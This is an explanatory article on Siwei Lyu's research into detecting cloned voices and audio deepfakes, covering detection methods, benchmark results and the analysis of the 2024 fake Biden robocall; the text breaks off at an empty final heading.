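# Siwei Lyu on Audio Deepfakes and Voice Cloning

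## What is a voice clone, and how did Siwei Lyu come to study them?

Siwei Lyu is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York, who develops software that separates synthetic images, video and speech from real recordings. Reporters who cannot tell whether a clip is genuine send it to Lyu weekly, according to the University at Buffalo's *For spotting deepfakes, journalists turn to AI expert Siwei Lyu* (2023). Their outlets include Reuters, USA Today and Agence France-Presse. They turn to Lyu partly because the lab's programs score a file in less than a second. Lyu and the lab's students then inspect the material themselves and write the newsroom a short report. Lyu's curriculum vitae (2026) also lists testimony to the US House of Representatives in 2019, 2024 and 2025.

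An audio deepfake is speech generated or altered with AI and presented as a real recording of a person. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Synthetic voices also have honest uses. *AI-Synthesized Voice Detection Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (Sun, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which Lyu co-wrote, mentions home assistants and voices for people who have lost their speech to a stroke or to ALS, a disease of the motor nerves.

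### From a short sample to a sound wave

Early voice cloning systems joined recorded fragments of speech, so every new voice needed its own large database. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, describe how this changed around 2018, when researchers began to condition speech generators on a compact description of the speaker. A few seconds of audio were then enough to clone a voice.

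A neural network called the speaker encoder converts those few seconds of audio into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice regardless of the words spoken. Engineers train the encoder on a security task, verifying a speaker's identity from a recording, so the embedding retains what distinguishes one voice from another. A second network, the acoustic model, has already learned from many other speakers how text corresponds to speech. It combines the embedding with a new text to produce a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The last network, the neural vocoder, turns the spectrogram into a sound wave that a phone or loudspeaker can play.

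That last step is hard because a spectrogram holds less information than the sound it depicts. *VocBench* (AlBadawy, Gibiansky and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of vocoders that Lyu co-wrote, used spectrograms with 80 frequency bands and a new column every 12.5 milliseconds. One second of speech is therefore 80 columns of 80 values, or 6,400 numbers, while the sound wave for the same second has 24,000 at the paper's sampling rate. The vocoder has to fill in the missing information, and this leaves faint traces, called artifacts, that Lyu's group later used to detect synthetic speech.

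Using a short sample has drawbacks. Sun and colleagues note in the survey that embeddings capture rhythm and emotion poorly, that a noisy sample degrades the result, and that background sound can leak from the sample into the clone. They also describe newer systems that change this sequence. Some merge the acoustic model and the vocoder into one network, and others replace the spectrogram with the compressed audio codes of a codec, a program that shrinks sound files.

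A clone can also start from speech instead of text. In 2023 Sun and colleagues sorted voice synthesis into two categories. Text-to-speech turns written text into spoken audio. Voice conversion makes one speaker's recorded speech sound like another speaker while keeping the original timing and emotion. Both methods usually use a neural vocoder as the last step. The 2026 survey adds a third category, voice cloning, for systems that take a text and a speaker embedding, but technically this is text-to-speech with a chosen speaker. In ordinary usage, the output of either method is a voice clone if it imitates a real person.

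### Scores and error rates

A detector scores how likely a recording is to be synthetic, and someone picks a threshold above which a recording counts as fake. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer real clips but misses more fakes. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 real clips and 1,000 fakes, and scores run from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector misses 20 fakes and wrongly flags 80 real clips. At 0.9, it flags only 10 real clips but misses 120 fakes. At 0.7, it makes 40 mistakes of each kind. This shared rate of 40 in 1,000, or 4%, is called the equal error rate, and lower is better.

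The measure lets researchers compare detectors without arguing over thresholds, and most papers on fake speech report it, but it is easy to misread. Suppose the same detector screens 10,000 voicemails, 100 of which are fake. At the balanced threshold, it catches 96 of the fakes but also flags 396 genuine messages, so about four in five alarms are false. Outside a laboratory, no one knows exactly where the balanced threshold lies, because finding it requires recordings already known to be real or fake. Lyu told the University at Buffalo in 2023 that detection algorithms are probabilistic and cannot give a definite answer for some inputs, so people should work alongside them.

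### From splices to synthetic speech

Lyu trained in image forensics. Lyu's early papers, several of them written with Hany Farid while Lyu was a doctoral student at Dartmouth College, are about authenticating artworks and distinguishing photographs from computer graphics. Speech is still a small part of Lyu's more than 250 publications, and that work grew out of the image research. In 2012, Lyu and two colleagues at the University at Albany published a method for finding doctored regions of a photograph by their inconsistent noise, and they applied the same idea to sound that year.

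Pan, Zhang and Lyu, in *Detecting Splicing in Digital Audios Using Local Noise Level Estimation*, looked for places where an editor had inserted part of one recording into another. Two recordings seldom have the same background noise, so an insert should appear as a jump in the noise level. The difficulty is to measure the noise without a clean copy for comparison. Their method relies on kurtosis, a number that expresses how sharply peaked a set of values is. When they split clean speech into frequency bands, they found roughly the same kurtosis in most of them. Added noise lowers it, by an amount that depends on how strong the signal in the band is:

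√(measured kurtosis in a band) = √(clean kurtosis) × (v − n) / v

Here v is the total variance of the signal in that band and n is the variance of the noise. If n is 2, a band with v = 10 keeps 80% of the original root, and a band with v = 4 keeps half. The two unknowns, the clean kurtosis and n, are assumed to be the same in every band, so a few bands are enough to solve for them. Repeating the calculation over short stretches of the recording gives the noise level over time.

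On 452 clips of clean speech with artificial noise, the estimates were close to the true values. The average estimate was 20.00 decibels for a true signal-to-noise ratio of 20, and 30.73 for a ratio of 30. For a more realistic test, Pan and colleagues cut phrases from an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* and pasted them into recorded sentences, in one case replacing "microorganisms" with "the eye of the great fish". They adjusted volume and speed to make the result sound natural, but the inserts still stood out. However, they tested only two hand-made forgeries this way, and wrote that a reliable splice detector was still in development. The method also depends on there being a join, so it doesn't apply to a recording generated entirely by a program.

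Lyu took up that second problem in 2019, in a paper with Farid and the doctoral student Ehab AlBadawy on statistical irregularities in synthetic speech. Sun and colleagues count its method among the earliest of its kind. Lyu's home page says a 2019 Google award was for detecting audio deepfakes, but the curriculum vitae gives it a title about fake videos. The first grant on the list that is clearly for audio is $100,000 from Facebook, for 2021 and 2022.

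By then the group was also building voice conversion systems. AlBadawy and Lyu (2020), in *Voice Conversion Using Speech-to-Speech Neuro-Style Transfer*, compared the task to the work of an impressionist, who copies both a voice and a manner of speaking. Their converter combined two kinds of generative network and used WaveNet, a neural vocoder, as its final stage. They tested whether the output kept the original words and matched the target speaker's identity. They also used ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of real and fake speech for testing detectors, to measure how hard the output was to distinguish from a human voice.

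Next, during an internship at Facebook AI, AlBadawy and colleagues studied the vocoder on its own. They trained six vocoders under the same conditions on three collections of English read aloud. Two are autoregressive, meaning they compute the sound wave one sample at a time, each based on the previous ones. Two are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns by competing against a network that judges its output. The other two are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Listeners rated the results from 1 to 5.

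| Vocoder | Type | LJ Speech (one speaker) | LibriTTS (many speakers) | VCTK (many speakers) | Seconds of ordinary processor time per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | Autoregressive | 3.68 | 3.75 | 3.95 | far slower, no figure |
| WaveRNN | Autoregressive | 3.96 | 3.74 | 3.94 | far slower, no figure |
| MelGAN | GAN | 3.73 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 0.029 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | GAN | 3.99 | 3.82 | 3.87 | 0.576 |
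| WaveGrad | Diffusion | 3.85 | 3.48 | 3.77 | 9.858 |
| DiffWave | Diffusion | 4.07 | 3.80 | 3.86 | 4.452 |
| Real recordings | | 4.10 | 4.03 | 3.98 | |

The best vocoder scored within 0.03 points of the real recordings on two of the three collections, which is inside the margin of error. The gap was wider on LibriTTS, where the test used speakers absent from the training data. The samples were small (AlBadawy and colleagues report ten clips in one place and twenty in another). Each vocoder also worked from the spectrogram of a real recording, so the scores measure only the final step of voice cloning. No type of vocoder was best throughout. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GAN vocoders beat the other two types on speed and quality, but the benchmark supports only the claim about speed.

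*VocBench* does not discuss detection, but the same people turned to it next. In *INSuRE+C Audio Deepfake Detection*, a set of project slides with Lyu as faculty adviser, Sun and AlBadawy (2022) proposed to recognise synthetic speech by identifying the vocoder that produced it. They opened with a demonstration of AlBadawy's own voice converter and complained that the field lacked a large collection of vocoder output for training detectors. People who had just trained six vocoders were well placed to make one. Sun and AlBadawy compared vocoder output with the original recordings and concluded that each vocoder leaves its own artifacts, which they likened to a fingerprint. The dataset that Sun and colleagues released in 2023 uses the same six vocoders as *VocBench*. This overlap in people, tools and data makes a strong case that the generation work contributed to the detector.

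The benchmark is also useful to anyone trying to make synthetic voices sound more natural, whatever the voices are for. *BigVSAN* (2023), a paper on improving GAN vocoders, used it to train modified versions of MelGAN and Parallel WaveGAN, and both scored better than the originals on all three collections.

### The threat

Lyu's papers describe one 2019 fraud more than once. According to the survey by Sun and colleagues, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate the chief executive of a UK energy company's parent firm and obtained a transfer of $243,000. In the 2023 paper, the voice is that of the UK company's own chief executive, and an employee sends the money. The survey's account is later and more specific, and is probably the safer one to repeat. In both accounts, the fraud worked because someone followed an instruction in a voice that seemed to belong to a superior.

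Voice clones raise concerns beyond money. Sun and colleagues describe internet trolls who used free cloning tools to make celebrities appear to say anything from jokes to hate speech, and the survey cites the robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden in 2024. Lyu showed how little skill such fakes take in a 2023 demonstration video, in which the Buffalo Bills quarterback Josh Allen appears to announce that, in a universe created by AI, his team had won a game it really lost. ChatGPT wrote the words, and a service called Prime Voice AI produced the voice. The University at Buffalo reported that every tool was free and ran in a web browser.

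In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan sent letters to four voice-cloning companies, citing among other cases New Hampshire families who had allegedly fallen for an imitation of a relative's voice. Biometric Update's article on the letters, *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*, reports an FBI figure of $893 million lost to AI-related scams in 2025, but gives no separate amount for cloned voices. The FBI's complaint centre also depends on what people report, and a victim who never suspected that the voice on the phone was synthetic would have no reason to mention AI.

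## How do Lyu's methods detect synthetic speech, and how well do they work?

Lyu's group has published three main methods for detecting synthetic speech. The 2019 method measures frequency relationships that are unusual in a human voice. The 2023 method looks for traces of the neural vocoder, and the 2025 method compares single vowels with the way a known person pronounces them. Each did well on the group's own recordings, but unfamiliar generators and poorer recordings have made detection much harder.

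### Phases that line up too well

A Fourier transform splits a sound into pure tones and gives each tone a strength and a phase, which is its position in its cycle. An ordinary spectrum shows only the strengths. AlBadawy, Lyu and Farid (2019), in *Detecting AI-Synthesized Speech Using Bispectral Analysis*, used the bispectrum, which compares three tones at a time and takes account of both:

B(ω₁, ω₂) = Y(ω₁) × Y(ω₂) × Y*(ω₁ + ω₂)

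Y(ω) is a complex number that holds the strength and phase of the tone at frequency ω, and the asterisk reverses the sign of the phase. The phase of the result is therefore the sum of the two lower tones' phases minus the phase of the highest. For example, if tones at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 hertz have phases of 40, 70 and 110 degrees, the phase of the result is zero. AlBadawy and colleagues repeated the calculation over short overlapping stretches of each recording and averaged the values. The values add up if the highest tone's phase follows the sum of the other two in every stretch, and mostly cancel if the phases are unrelated. Dividing the average by the strengths of the tones gives the bicoherence, which runs from 0 to 1.

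The synthetic recordings generally had a larger bicoherence than human speech, with more regular phases. AlBadawy and colleagues suspected that this was because the generators make each new sample of sound depend on samples far back in time. To test this, they disabled connections in WaveNet by setting some of its filter values to zero. The more connections they cut, the closer the size of the bicoherence came to human levels, but the phases hardly changed. They called this evidence preliminary. In 2023 Sun and colleagues proposed instead that a real voice's phases are scrambled as it bounces around a room before reaching the microphone, which doesn't happen to a generated voice. If so, playing a fake through a loudspeaker and recording it again might remove the cue, though neither group reported trying this.

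The detector reduces the bicoherence to eight numbers (the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of its magnitude and of its phase) and passes them to five linear classifiers, one for each speech generator. It labels a recording synthetic if the highest of the five scores exceeds a threshold. The dataset contained 1,845 recordings. Of these, 100 came from nine podcast speakers, and the rest were synthetic speech from Amazon, Apple, Baidu, Google's WaveNet and the voice-cloning service Lyrebird.

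The detector reached an area under the curve of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen fake scored higher than a randomly chosen human recording 99 times in 100. Compressing the files to 64 kilobits per second made no difference. Adding noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, followed by milder compression, lowered the figure to 0.88. Training left only about 30 human recordings for the test, so even the 0.99 is based on little data.

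The method did poorly in an independent test two years later. In *Synthetic speech detection through short-term and long-term prediction traces*, Borrelli, Bestagini and colleagues (2021) computed the same eight numbers for the ASVspoof 2019 collection. Accuracy was at most 73% on generators that had supplied training data. It fell to 59% on a set in which 11 of the 13 generators were new, where guessing would give about 50%. It was at most 55% on one new system based on WaveNet, the generator that AlBadawy and colleagues had studied in detail. The replication was not exact, because Borrelli and colleagues analysed stretches of 128 to 512 samples instead of the original 64. However, their shorter stretches did slightly worse than the longer ones, so the original length would probably not have done better.

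Neural networks that learn their own features have since replaced bispectral analysis as a stand-alone detector, but related statistics are still useful as a supplement. *Cyclostationarity Analysis as a Complement to Self-Supervised Representations for Speech Deepfake Detection* combines a hand-designed measure of spectral correlation with a large pretrained speech model. The combination cut the equal error rate on ASVspoof 2019 from 8.28% to 0.98%.

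### Teaching a detector to name the vocoder

Sun and colleagues based the 2023 method on RawNet2, a network that other researchers had designed to recognise speakers and later adapted to detect fake speech. RawNet2 works directly on the sound wave, whereas a detector that starts from a spectrogram loses some of the fine detail that may contain vocoder artifacts. Its first layer is a bank of filters, each passing one band of frequencies, and deeper layers combine the filtered signals into features.

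To isolate those artifacts in the training data, Sun and colleagues took 13,201 clips of people reading audiobooks, about 35 hours of audio, and turned each clip into a spectrogram. They then used six vocoders to rebuild the sound from each spectrogram. The resulting dataset, LibriSeVoc, pairs every real clip with six copies that have the same words, speaker and microphone, so the vocoder is the main difference between them. This procedure, which they call self-vocoding, also takes few resources because it doesn't require a complete voice-cloning system.

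They gave the network two tasks that share the same features. One output classifies a clip as real or fake, and the other names the vocoder. Training minimises a combined loss:

L = λ × L_b + (1 − λ) × L_m

L_b penalizes errors in telling real clips from fake ones, L_m penalizes naming the wrong vocoder, and λ, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.5, sets the balance between them. A network trained only to tell real from fake can rely on any accidental difference between the real and fake clips. Training it to name the vocoder as well pushes the shared features towards differences between vocoders.

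On LibriSeVoc, the equal error rate was 0.13%, against 0.17% for RawNet2 without the naming task. The test included 2,641 real clips, so the gap amounts to misclassifying about one real clip and six fakes. The improvement was clearer on ASVspoof 2019, where the error rate fell from 6.10% to 4.54%. In an earlier version of the study, *Exposing AI-Synthesized Human Voices Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts*, Sun, Jia and colleagues (2023) tried ten values of λ on an older form of the dataset. The error rate was 2.69% without the naming task and between 1.41% and 2.19% with it. The naming task therefore seems to help on familiar data, but the error rate rose and fell irregularly as λ changed, so the choice of 0.5 may be partly luck.

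The results were very different on unfamiliar data. Sun and colleagues tested the detectors they had trained on LibriSeVoc on WaveFake, a public collection that other researchers had built from one woman's recordings. The table gives equal error rates in per cent.

| Vocoder in WaveFake | Also in LibriSeVoc? | RawNet2 | RawNet2 with naming task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelGAN | Yes | 3.39 | 2.16 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | Yes | 44.31 | 35.53 |
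| WaveGlow | No | 0.58 | 4.60 |
| Multi-band MelGAN | No | 23.34 | 31.38 |
| Full-band MelGAN | No | 43.82 | 45.35 |
| HiFi-GAN | No | 33.38 | 35.80 |
| All | | 25.98 | 26.95 |

The naming task helped with both familiar vocoders and hurt with all four new ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that what the detector learns is tied to the vocoders in its training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Parallel WaveGAN was in the training data and the error rate on it was still 36%. The speaker, recording conditions and sampling rate had also changed, and any of these may matter as much as the vocoder.

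The 2026 survey by Sun and colleagues describes the method more favorably, crediting the detector with "strong cross-attack accuracy". It presents the low figures for WaveFake and ASVspoof as a comparison of familiar with unfamiliar data. According to the 2023 paper, however, those figures came from detectors retrained on each collection, and the figure for a detector trained on LibriSeVoc and tested on WaveFake is the 26.95% in the table.

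The method also detects synthesis only indirectly. It relies on the assumption that genuine speech seldom passes through a neural vocoder, so a real recording that had done so could trigger a false alarm. According to the survey, LibriSeVoc contains no output from newer systems that generate the sound wave in a single network or from codec tokens, which may leave different traces.

### Checking the vowels of a known speaker

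Both earlier methods test whether a recording is synthetic, whoever is speaking. In a court case, the question is often whether the recording is a fake of one particular person whose real voice has been recorded. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a method for such cases in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*. A segment is a single speech sound, such as a vowel.

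Yang and colleagues measured formants, the frequencies at which the throat and mouth resonate. The first formant falls as the tongue rises, the second rises as the tongue moves forward, and the third usually drops when the speaker rounds the lips. Accent and anatomy both affect these values. Californians, for example, pronounce the vowel in "dude" with the tongue further forward than many other Americans. Speech generators learn by minimising their average error over many examples, which tends to smooth away such personal detail. The researchers suspect that this is why some clones sound human but not quite like the person being cloned.

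They cloned six American English speakers with two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Parrot AI, and generated more than 250 sentences for each. Four of the speakers came from YouTube interviews and two from studio-quality public datasets. Software marked where each vowel began and ended, and the researchers checked its work on the interviews by hand. For each speaker they fitted one statistical model to the real measurements and another to the fake ones, then computed a likelihood ratio for each vowel:

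LR = probability of the measurement if real / probability of the measurement if fake

A ratio of 4 means that the measurement is four times as probable under the model of the real voice. The same procedure works for measurements taken over a whole recording, so they could compare the two kinds:

| Measurement | Equal error rate across the six speakers |
|---|---|
| Formants of the vowel in "foot" | 4.4–15.1% |
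| Formants of the speaker's next-best vowel | 10.5–27.8% |
| Formants averaged over the long term | 21.1–37.6% |
| MFCCs, a standard summary of the spectrum | 27.5–36.7% |
| Long-term pitch | 31.4–42.1% |

Long-term formants and MFCCs do well at telling real speakers apart, but they failed here, plausibly because a good clone copies the overall sound of its target. The success with vowels depends heavily on the vowel in "foot", which ranked first for all six speakers. That consistency makes a fluke less likely, but most of the runners-up gave only moderate or weak evidence by the paper's own standard.

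A difference from earlier recordings doesn't prove that a voice is fake, because people's voices change. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the same comparison on two genuine sessions by each speaker. For the interviews, these were usually more than three years apart. The "foot" vowel separated the genuine sessions too, but less well, with error rates of 17% to 28%. Recording quality may explain part of the remaining difference, because a clean synthetic file differs from a noisy interview in more than its vowels, and the clones of the YouTube speakers were easier to detect than those of the studio speakers.

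Judges and juries can follow this kind of evidence. An examiner can report, for instance, that the real speaker's tongue is further forward in a certain vowel than the clone's would be, and an opposing expert can measure the same vowels. A neural network gives only a score. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which detectors falsely flagged people with certain accents or speech impairments more often than others. In another study, a short silence at the start of the fakes was enough for a simple classifier to reach 98% accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that current detectors should not serve as primary evidence in court, and that their own method would need more validation before a court could use it.

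The method would also need a lot of speech. The recommended amount is about ten minutes of the disputed recording and as much verified speech from the same person, which rules out most voicemails. The method depends on accurate transcripts, is too slow for live use, and has been tried only on American English.

In similar work by other researchers, *Phoneme-Level Feature Discrepancies* reports that fakes often show inconsistencies at the level of individual speech sounds. *Profiling the Voice* (2026), from Wuhan University, models a speaker's sounds from real recordings alone, so an examiner doesn't need sample fakes from the right generator, which may be unknown in a real case. The Wuhan method uses broader sound categories when a clip is short. Because its measurements come from a neural network, it can identify a suspicious sound but can't describe the fault in terms of tongue and lips.

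### DeepFake-o-meter

The public can run several detectors on one file through the lab's free website, DeepFake-o-meter. *DeepFake-o-meter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) described a first version for video, and *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) added images and audio. A user registers with an email address, uploads an audio file and ticks the detectors to run. An ordinary account allows 30 submissions a day. The user can also say where the file came from and agree to share it for research.

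The detectors come from different laboratories and need different supporting software, so the server runs each one in a separate container, a package that holds a program with everything it depends on. In mid-2024 there were five for audio:

- RawNet2, trained on ASVspoof 2019.
- The version of RawNet2 with the vocoder-naming task, trained on LibriSeVoc.
- RawNet3, which also works on the raw sound wave.
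- LFCC-LCNN, a small network that works on a hand-designed summary of the spectrum.
- A detector built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

After about 30 seconds, the user sees a separate probability from each detector, with links to its code and paper. According to Ju and colleagues, each score reflects how closely the file resembles the real or fake examples in that detector's training data. A score of 90% therefore doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the clip is fake, and two detectors can disagree because they were trained on different examples.

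Between February and June 2024, 445 people submitted 4,091 tasks, and they used the image and video detectors far more than the audio ones. Ju and colleagues left measuring the detectors' accuracy on real-world files to future work.

### Outside the laboratory

In their survey, Sun and colleagues name domain shift as the main reason detectors fail. A detector is trained on one collection of recordings and then used on audio from another room, phone or compression format. To test the 2023 detector, Sun and colleagues resampled 40% of the LibriSeVoc test clips, added crowd noise to another 20% and left the rest alone. This mild damage raised the equal error rate from 0.13% to 2.73%, which is still low but about twenty times higher. Borrelli and colleagues' own method was 79% accurate on 1,000 clips they compressed the way WhatsApp does, compared with about 93% on the uncompressed collection.

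New generators reduce detection accuracy more. Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, tested eight detectors against one generator at a time. They count 17 generators, but their results list 15. All eight detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, and the new fakes were based on clean audiobook recordings. Lyu's vocoder detector was not among the eight, but plain RawNet2 was. The table gives equal error rates in per cent for some of the generators.

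| Generator | Best of eight detectors | RawNet2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-TTS | 2.31 | 38.93 |
| FastSpeech 2 | 2.58 | 23.10 |
| YourTTS | 5.46 | 30.31 |
| Vocos | 17.49 | 43.71 |
| RFWave | 23.58 | 32.57 |
| Matcha-TTS | 24.29 | 47.88 |
| MaskGCT | 24.94 | 62.44 |
| BigVGAN | 25.92 | 43.69 |

RawNet2's 62% error rate on MaskGCT, a system that works with codec tokens, means the detector tended to score the fakes as more genuine than the real speech.

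Even the middle column overstates how well detection works, because it shows the best detector for each generator, chosen after the test. The best detector for Matcha-TTS had an error rate of 65% on MaskGCT, and the best one for MaskGCT had an error rate of 48% on Matcha-TTS, which is close to guessing. Someone with a suspicious voicemail doesn't know which generator made it, so they can't know which detector to trust.

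Compression and language affected the strongest detectors less than the choice of speech generator did. One of these detectors had an error rate of 0.82% on a standard collection from 2021 and 2.85% on a companion collection of compressed speech. On Chinese speech, a detector that Mao and colleagues describe as robust had an error rate of 13%, and a weaker one had 49%.

Detectors built on XLS-R, a large model that Meta trained on unlabelled speech in 128 languages, have most of the lowest error rates. They have overtaken plain RawNet2, and the 2019 and 2023 results from Lyu's group are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to all eight detectors, since none had been trained on speech from the newer generators, and retraining on recent fakes would probably help. But every detector lacks such training when a new cloning service appears.

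In their survey, Sun and colleagues recommend combining acoustic traces with evidence from pronunciation and rhythm, and training on compressed and re-recorded speech. They expect such hybrids to generalise best, but say that unfamiliar generators and clones made from a short sample remain difficult. Users of DeepFake-o-meter have reason for caution even when its detectors agree, because three of the five audio detectors available in 2024 were trained on ASVspoof 2021. According to the survey, that dataset does not fully cover diffusion and codec-based generators. If all three detectors rate a new clone as real, the cause may be this shared gap in their training data.

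## What did Lyu find in the fake Biden robocall and other cloned-voice cases?

In January 2024, Siwei Lyu examined a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and concluded that it was probably made with software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices. The man who made the recording later confirmed this. When journalists ran the recording through ElevenLabs' own checking tool, they got a score of 2%, and no one has fully explained the difference.

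### The call and its consequences

On Sunday, 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a call that seemed to come from Biden. The voice complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into their primary and called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite expression of Biden's. It told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", although people who vote in the primary can also vote in November.

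Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the call. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, but the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, later reconstructed the weekend's events from emails and an interview with Kramer. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script at 8:57 on Saturday morning to an acquaintance who knew AI tools, and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150.

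NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) identified the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, who showed NBC text messages, call logs and payment records. Carpenter said the recording took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. That probably paid for a month of ElevenLabs' cheapest paid plan, which started at $1.

Kramer had asked a calling company for about 25,000 calls, but they stopped at 7:12 p.m., after 9,581 had gone out. He told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 registered Democrats. Neither figure shows how many people listened. The calls displayed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. In *‘What a bunch of malarkey’* (Swenson and Weissert, 2024), Gail Huntley, who received one of the calls, said she recognised Biden's voice instantly and realised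 the call was a scam only because the message made no sense.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, the largest penalty in the case, for the false phone number rather than the voice, under a law against displaying a misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls for the campaign, agreed to pay $1 million. Eighteen days after the robocall, the FCC had also ruled that existing restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI-generated ones.

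In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer had admitted ordering the call but testified that he meant it as a warning about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary, which the state held in defiance of the national party, was only a straw poll.

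The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued. They settled with Lingo and two other companies, according to the court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), but Kramer never appeared. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from such conduct nationwide. He refused to pay the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025).

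The federal rules could still loosen. Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked the FCC to let political groups make unsolicited artificial-voice calls to mobile phones. When public comment closed in October 2026, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

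### One recording, many scores

Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in Bloomberg's *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* that Lyu had run a copy of the robocall through ElevenLabs' free classifier and judged the company the likely source. The classifier scores how likely it is that a clip came from ElevenLabs' own software. Lyu said it was one of the first tools to try because so many people use that software. Bloomberg had run its own copy, from the New Hampshire attorney general, through the same classifier and got 2%. A low score doesn't mean that a human spoke the words, because another company's program could have produced them.

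Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, published the most detailed analysis of the robocall. In *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, its chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), says the company's software removed silence and noise, reduced the sound to telephone quality and cut it into 155 segments of 250 milliseconds. A neural network then scored each segment from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). The scores fell below the threshold of 0.3 after two seconds and stayed there.

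Pindrop then compared the artifacts with those of 122 text-to-speech systems. It reported a 99% likelihood that the source was ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". Press accounts tended to omit that qualification. The artifacts were strongest in phrases with many sounds like the "f" in "preference", and weak in "What a bunch of malarkey".

For the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero tried four free tools in March 2024, including DeepFake-o-meter, the website run by Lyu's lab (*AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, 2024). Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice attacks are here to put detection to the real-world test* adds a score from another company, Clarity, citing Bloomberg.

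| Tool | Who ran it | Copy of the call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs classifier | Bloomberg, January | Attorney general's | 2% |
| ElevenLabs classifier | PolitiFact, March | Attorney general's | 2% |
| ElevenLabs classifier | Pindrop and Bloomberg, January | Pindrop's cleaned copy | 84% |
| ElevenLabs classifier | Lyu, January | Not stated | Likely ElevenLabs, no score given |
| Pindrop's own system | Pindrop, January | 39-second clip, origin not stated | 99% ElevenLabs or similar |
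| Clarity | Not stated | Not stated | 80% likely a deepfake |
| DeepFake-o-meter | PolitiFact, March | Attorney general's | 69.7% likely AI-generated |
| AI or Not | PolitiFact, March | Attorney general's | "Likely human" |
| PlayHT | PolitiFact, March | Attorney general's | Error message at every attempt |

Carpenter's account, published in late February, showed that Lyu and Pindrop were right. Separately, an unnamed source told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs had traced the recording to a user and suspended the account. The 2% estimate was therefore wrong. It also misled people at the time. Biometric Update compared it with Clarity's 80% and concluded that no one knew whether the voice was AI or an actor.

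### Why the scores disagree

Lyu told Tuquero that compressing an audio file can destroy the features a detector relies on. Phone calls are a severe case because telephone networks compress speech and often discard its higher frequencies. A recording at telephone quality, 8,000 samples a second, can't hold frequencies above 4,000 hertz, where much of the energy in an "s" lies. Saving the call as a voicemail and converting the file for email can remove more detail. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel said the classifier could recognise the company's audio only in the raw file, and Balasubramaniyan agreed.

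Compression can't be the whole explanation, though. According to Murphy and colleagues, the only files available for immediate analysis were recordings of the phone call, so Pindrop's copy had also been through the telephone network, yet it scored 84% on the same classifier. Cleaning a file can't restore what compression removed, so enough evidence must have survived in at least one copy, and the moderator's rule was too strict.

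Noise may account for part of the gap. The chief executive of AI or Not blamed it for that tool's wrong answer, and Pindrop removed noise, among other things. The copies may also have contained different parts of the message. In NHPR's *NH authorities investigating robocall that uses artificially created Biden voice*, the message begins with "What a bunch of malarkey", the third sentence of the FCC's transcript, while Pindrop's clip included the first. The reporter may have been summarising loosely, or an answering machine may have missed the start. The calling company had also added a final sentence in a different voice, and a copy that included it would give a detector mixed evidence.

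Tuquero could not establish whether Pindrop had started from the attorney general's file. If it had, the cleaning explains the difference in scores. Otherwise, Pindrop may have had a better recording. Cleaning the attorney general's copy with Pindrop's process and scoring it again would help settle this. A fair test would also need a genuine phone recording of Biden, cleaned the same way, to check that the cleaning doesn't raise the score of real speech. Neither Pindrop nor the journalists describe such a test.

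Lyu reached the right conclusion, but his result is the hardest to assess because no one can check from the published evidence how he reached it. The classifier gave the attorney general's copy a score of 2% in January and again in March, so it would presumably have given Lyu the same score for that file. He therefore probably had a different copy, cleaned the file first, or used something besides the classifier. Pindrop had shared its cleaned version with Bloomberg, and if Lyu tested that file, his finding mostly repeats Pindrop's.

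### What a score of 69.7% means

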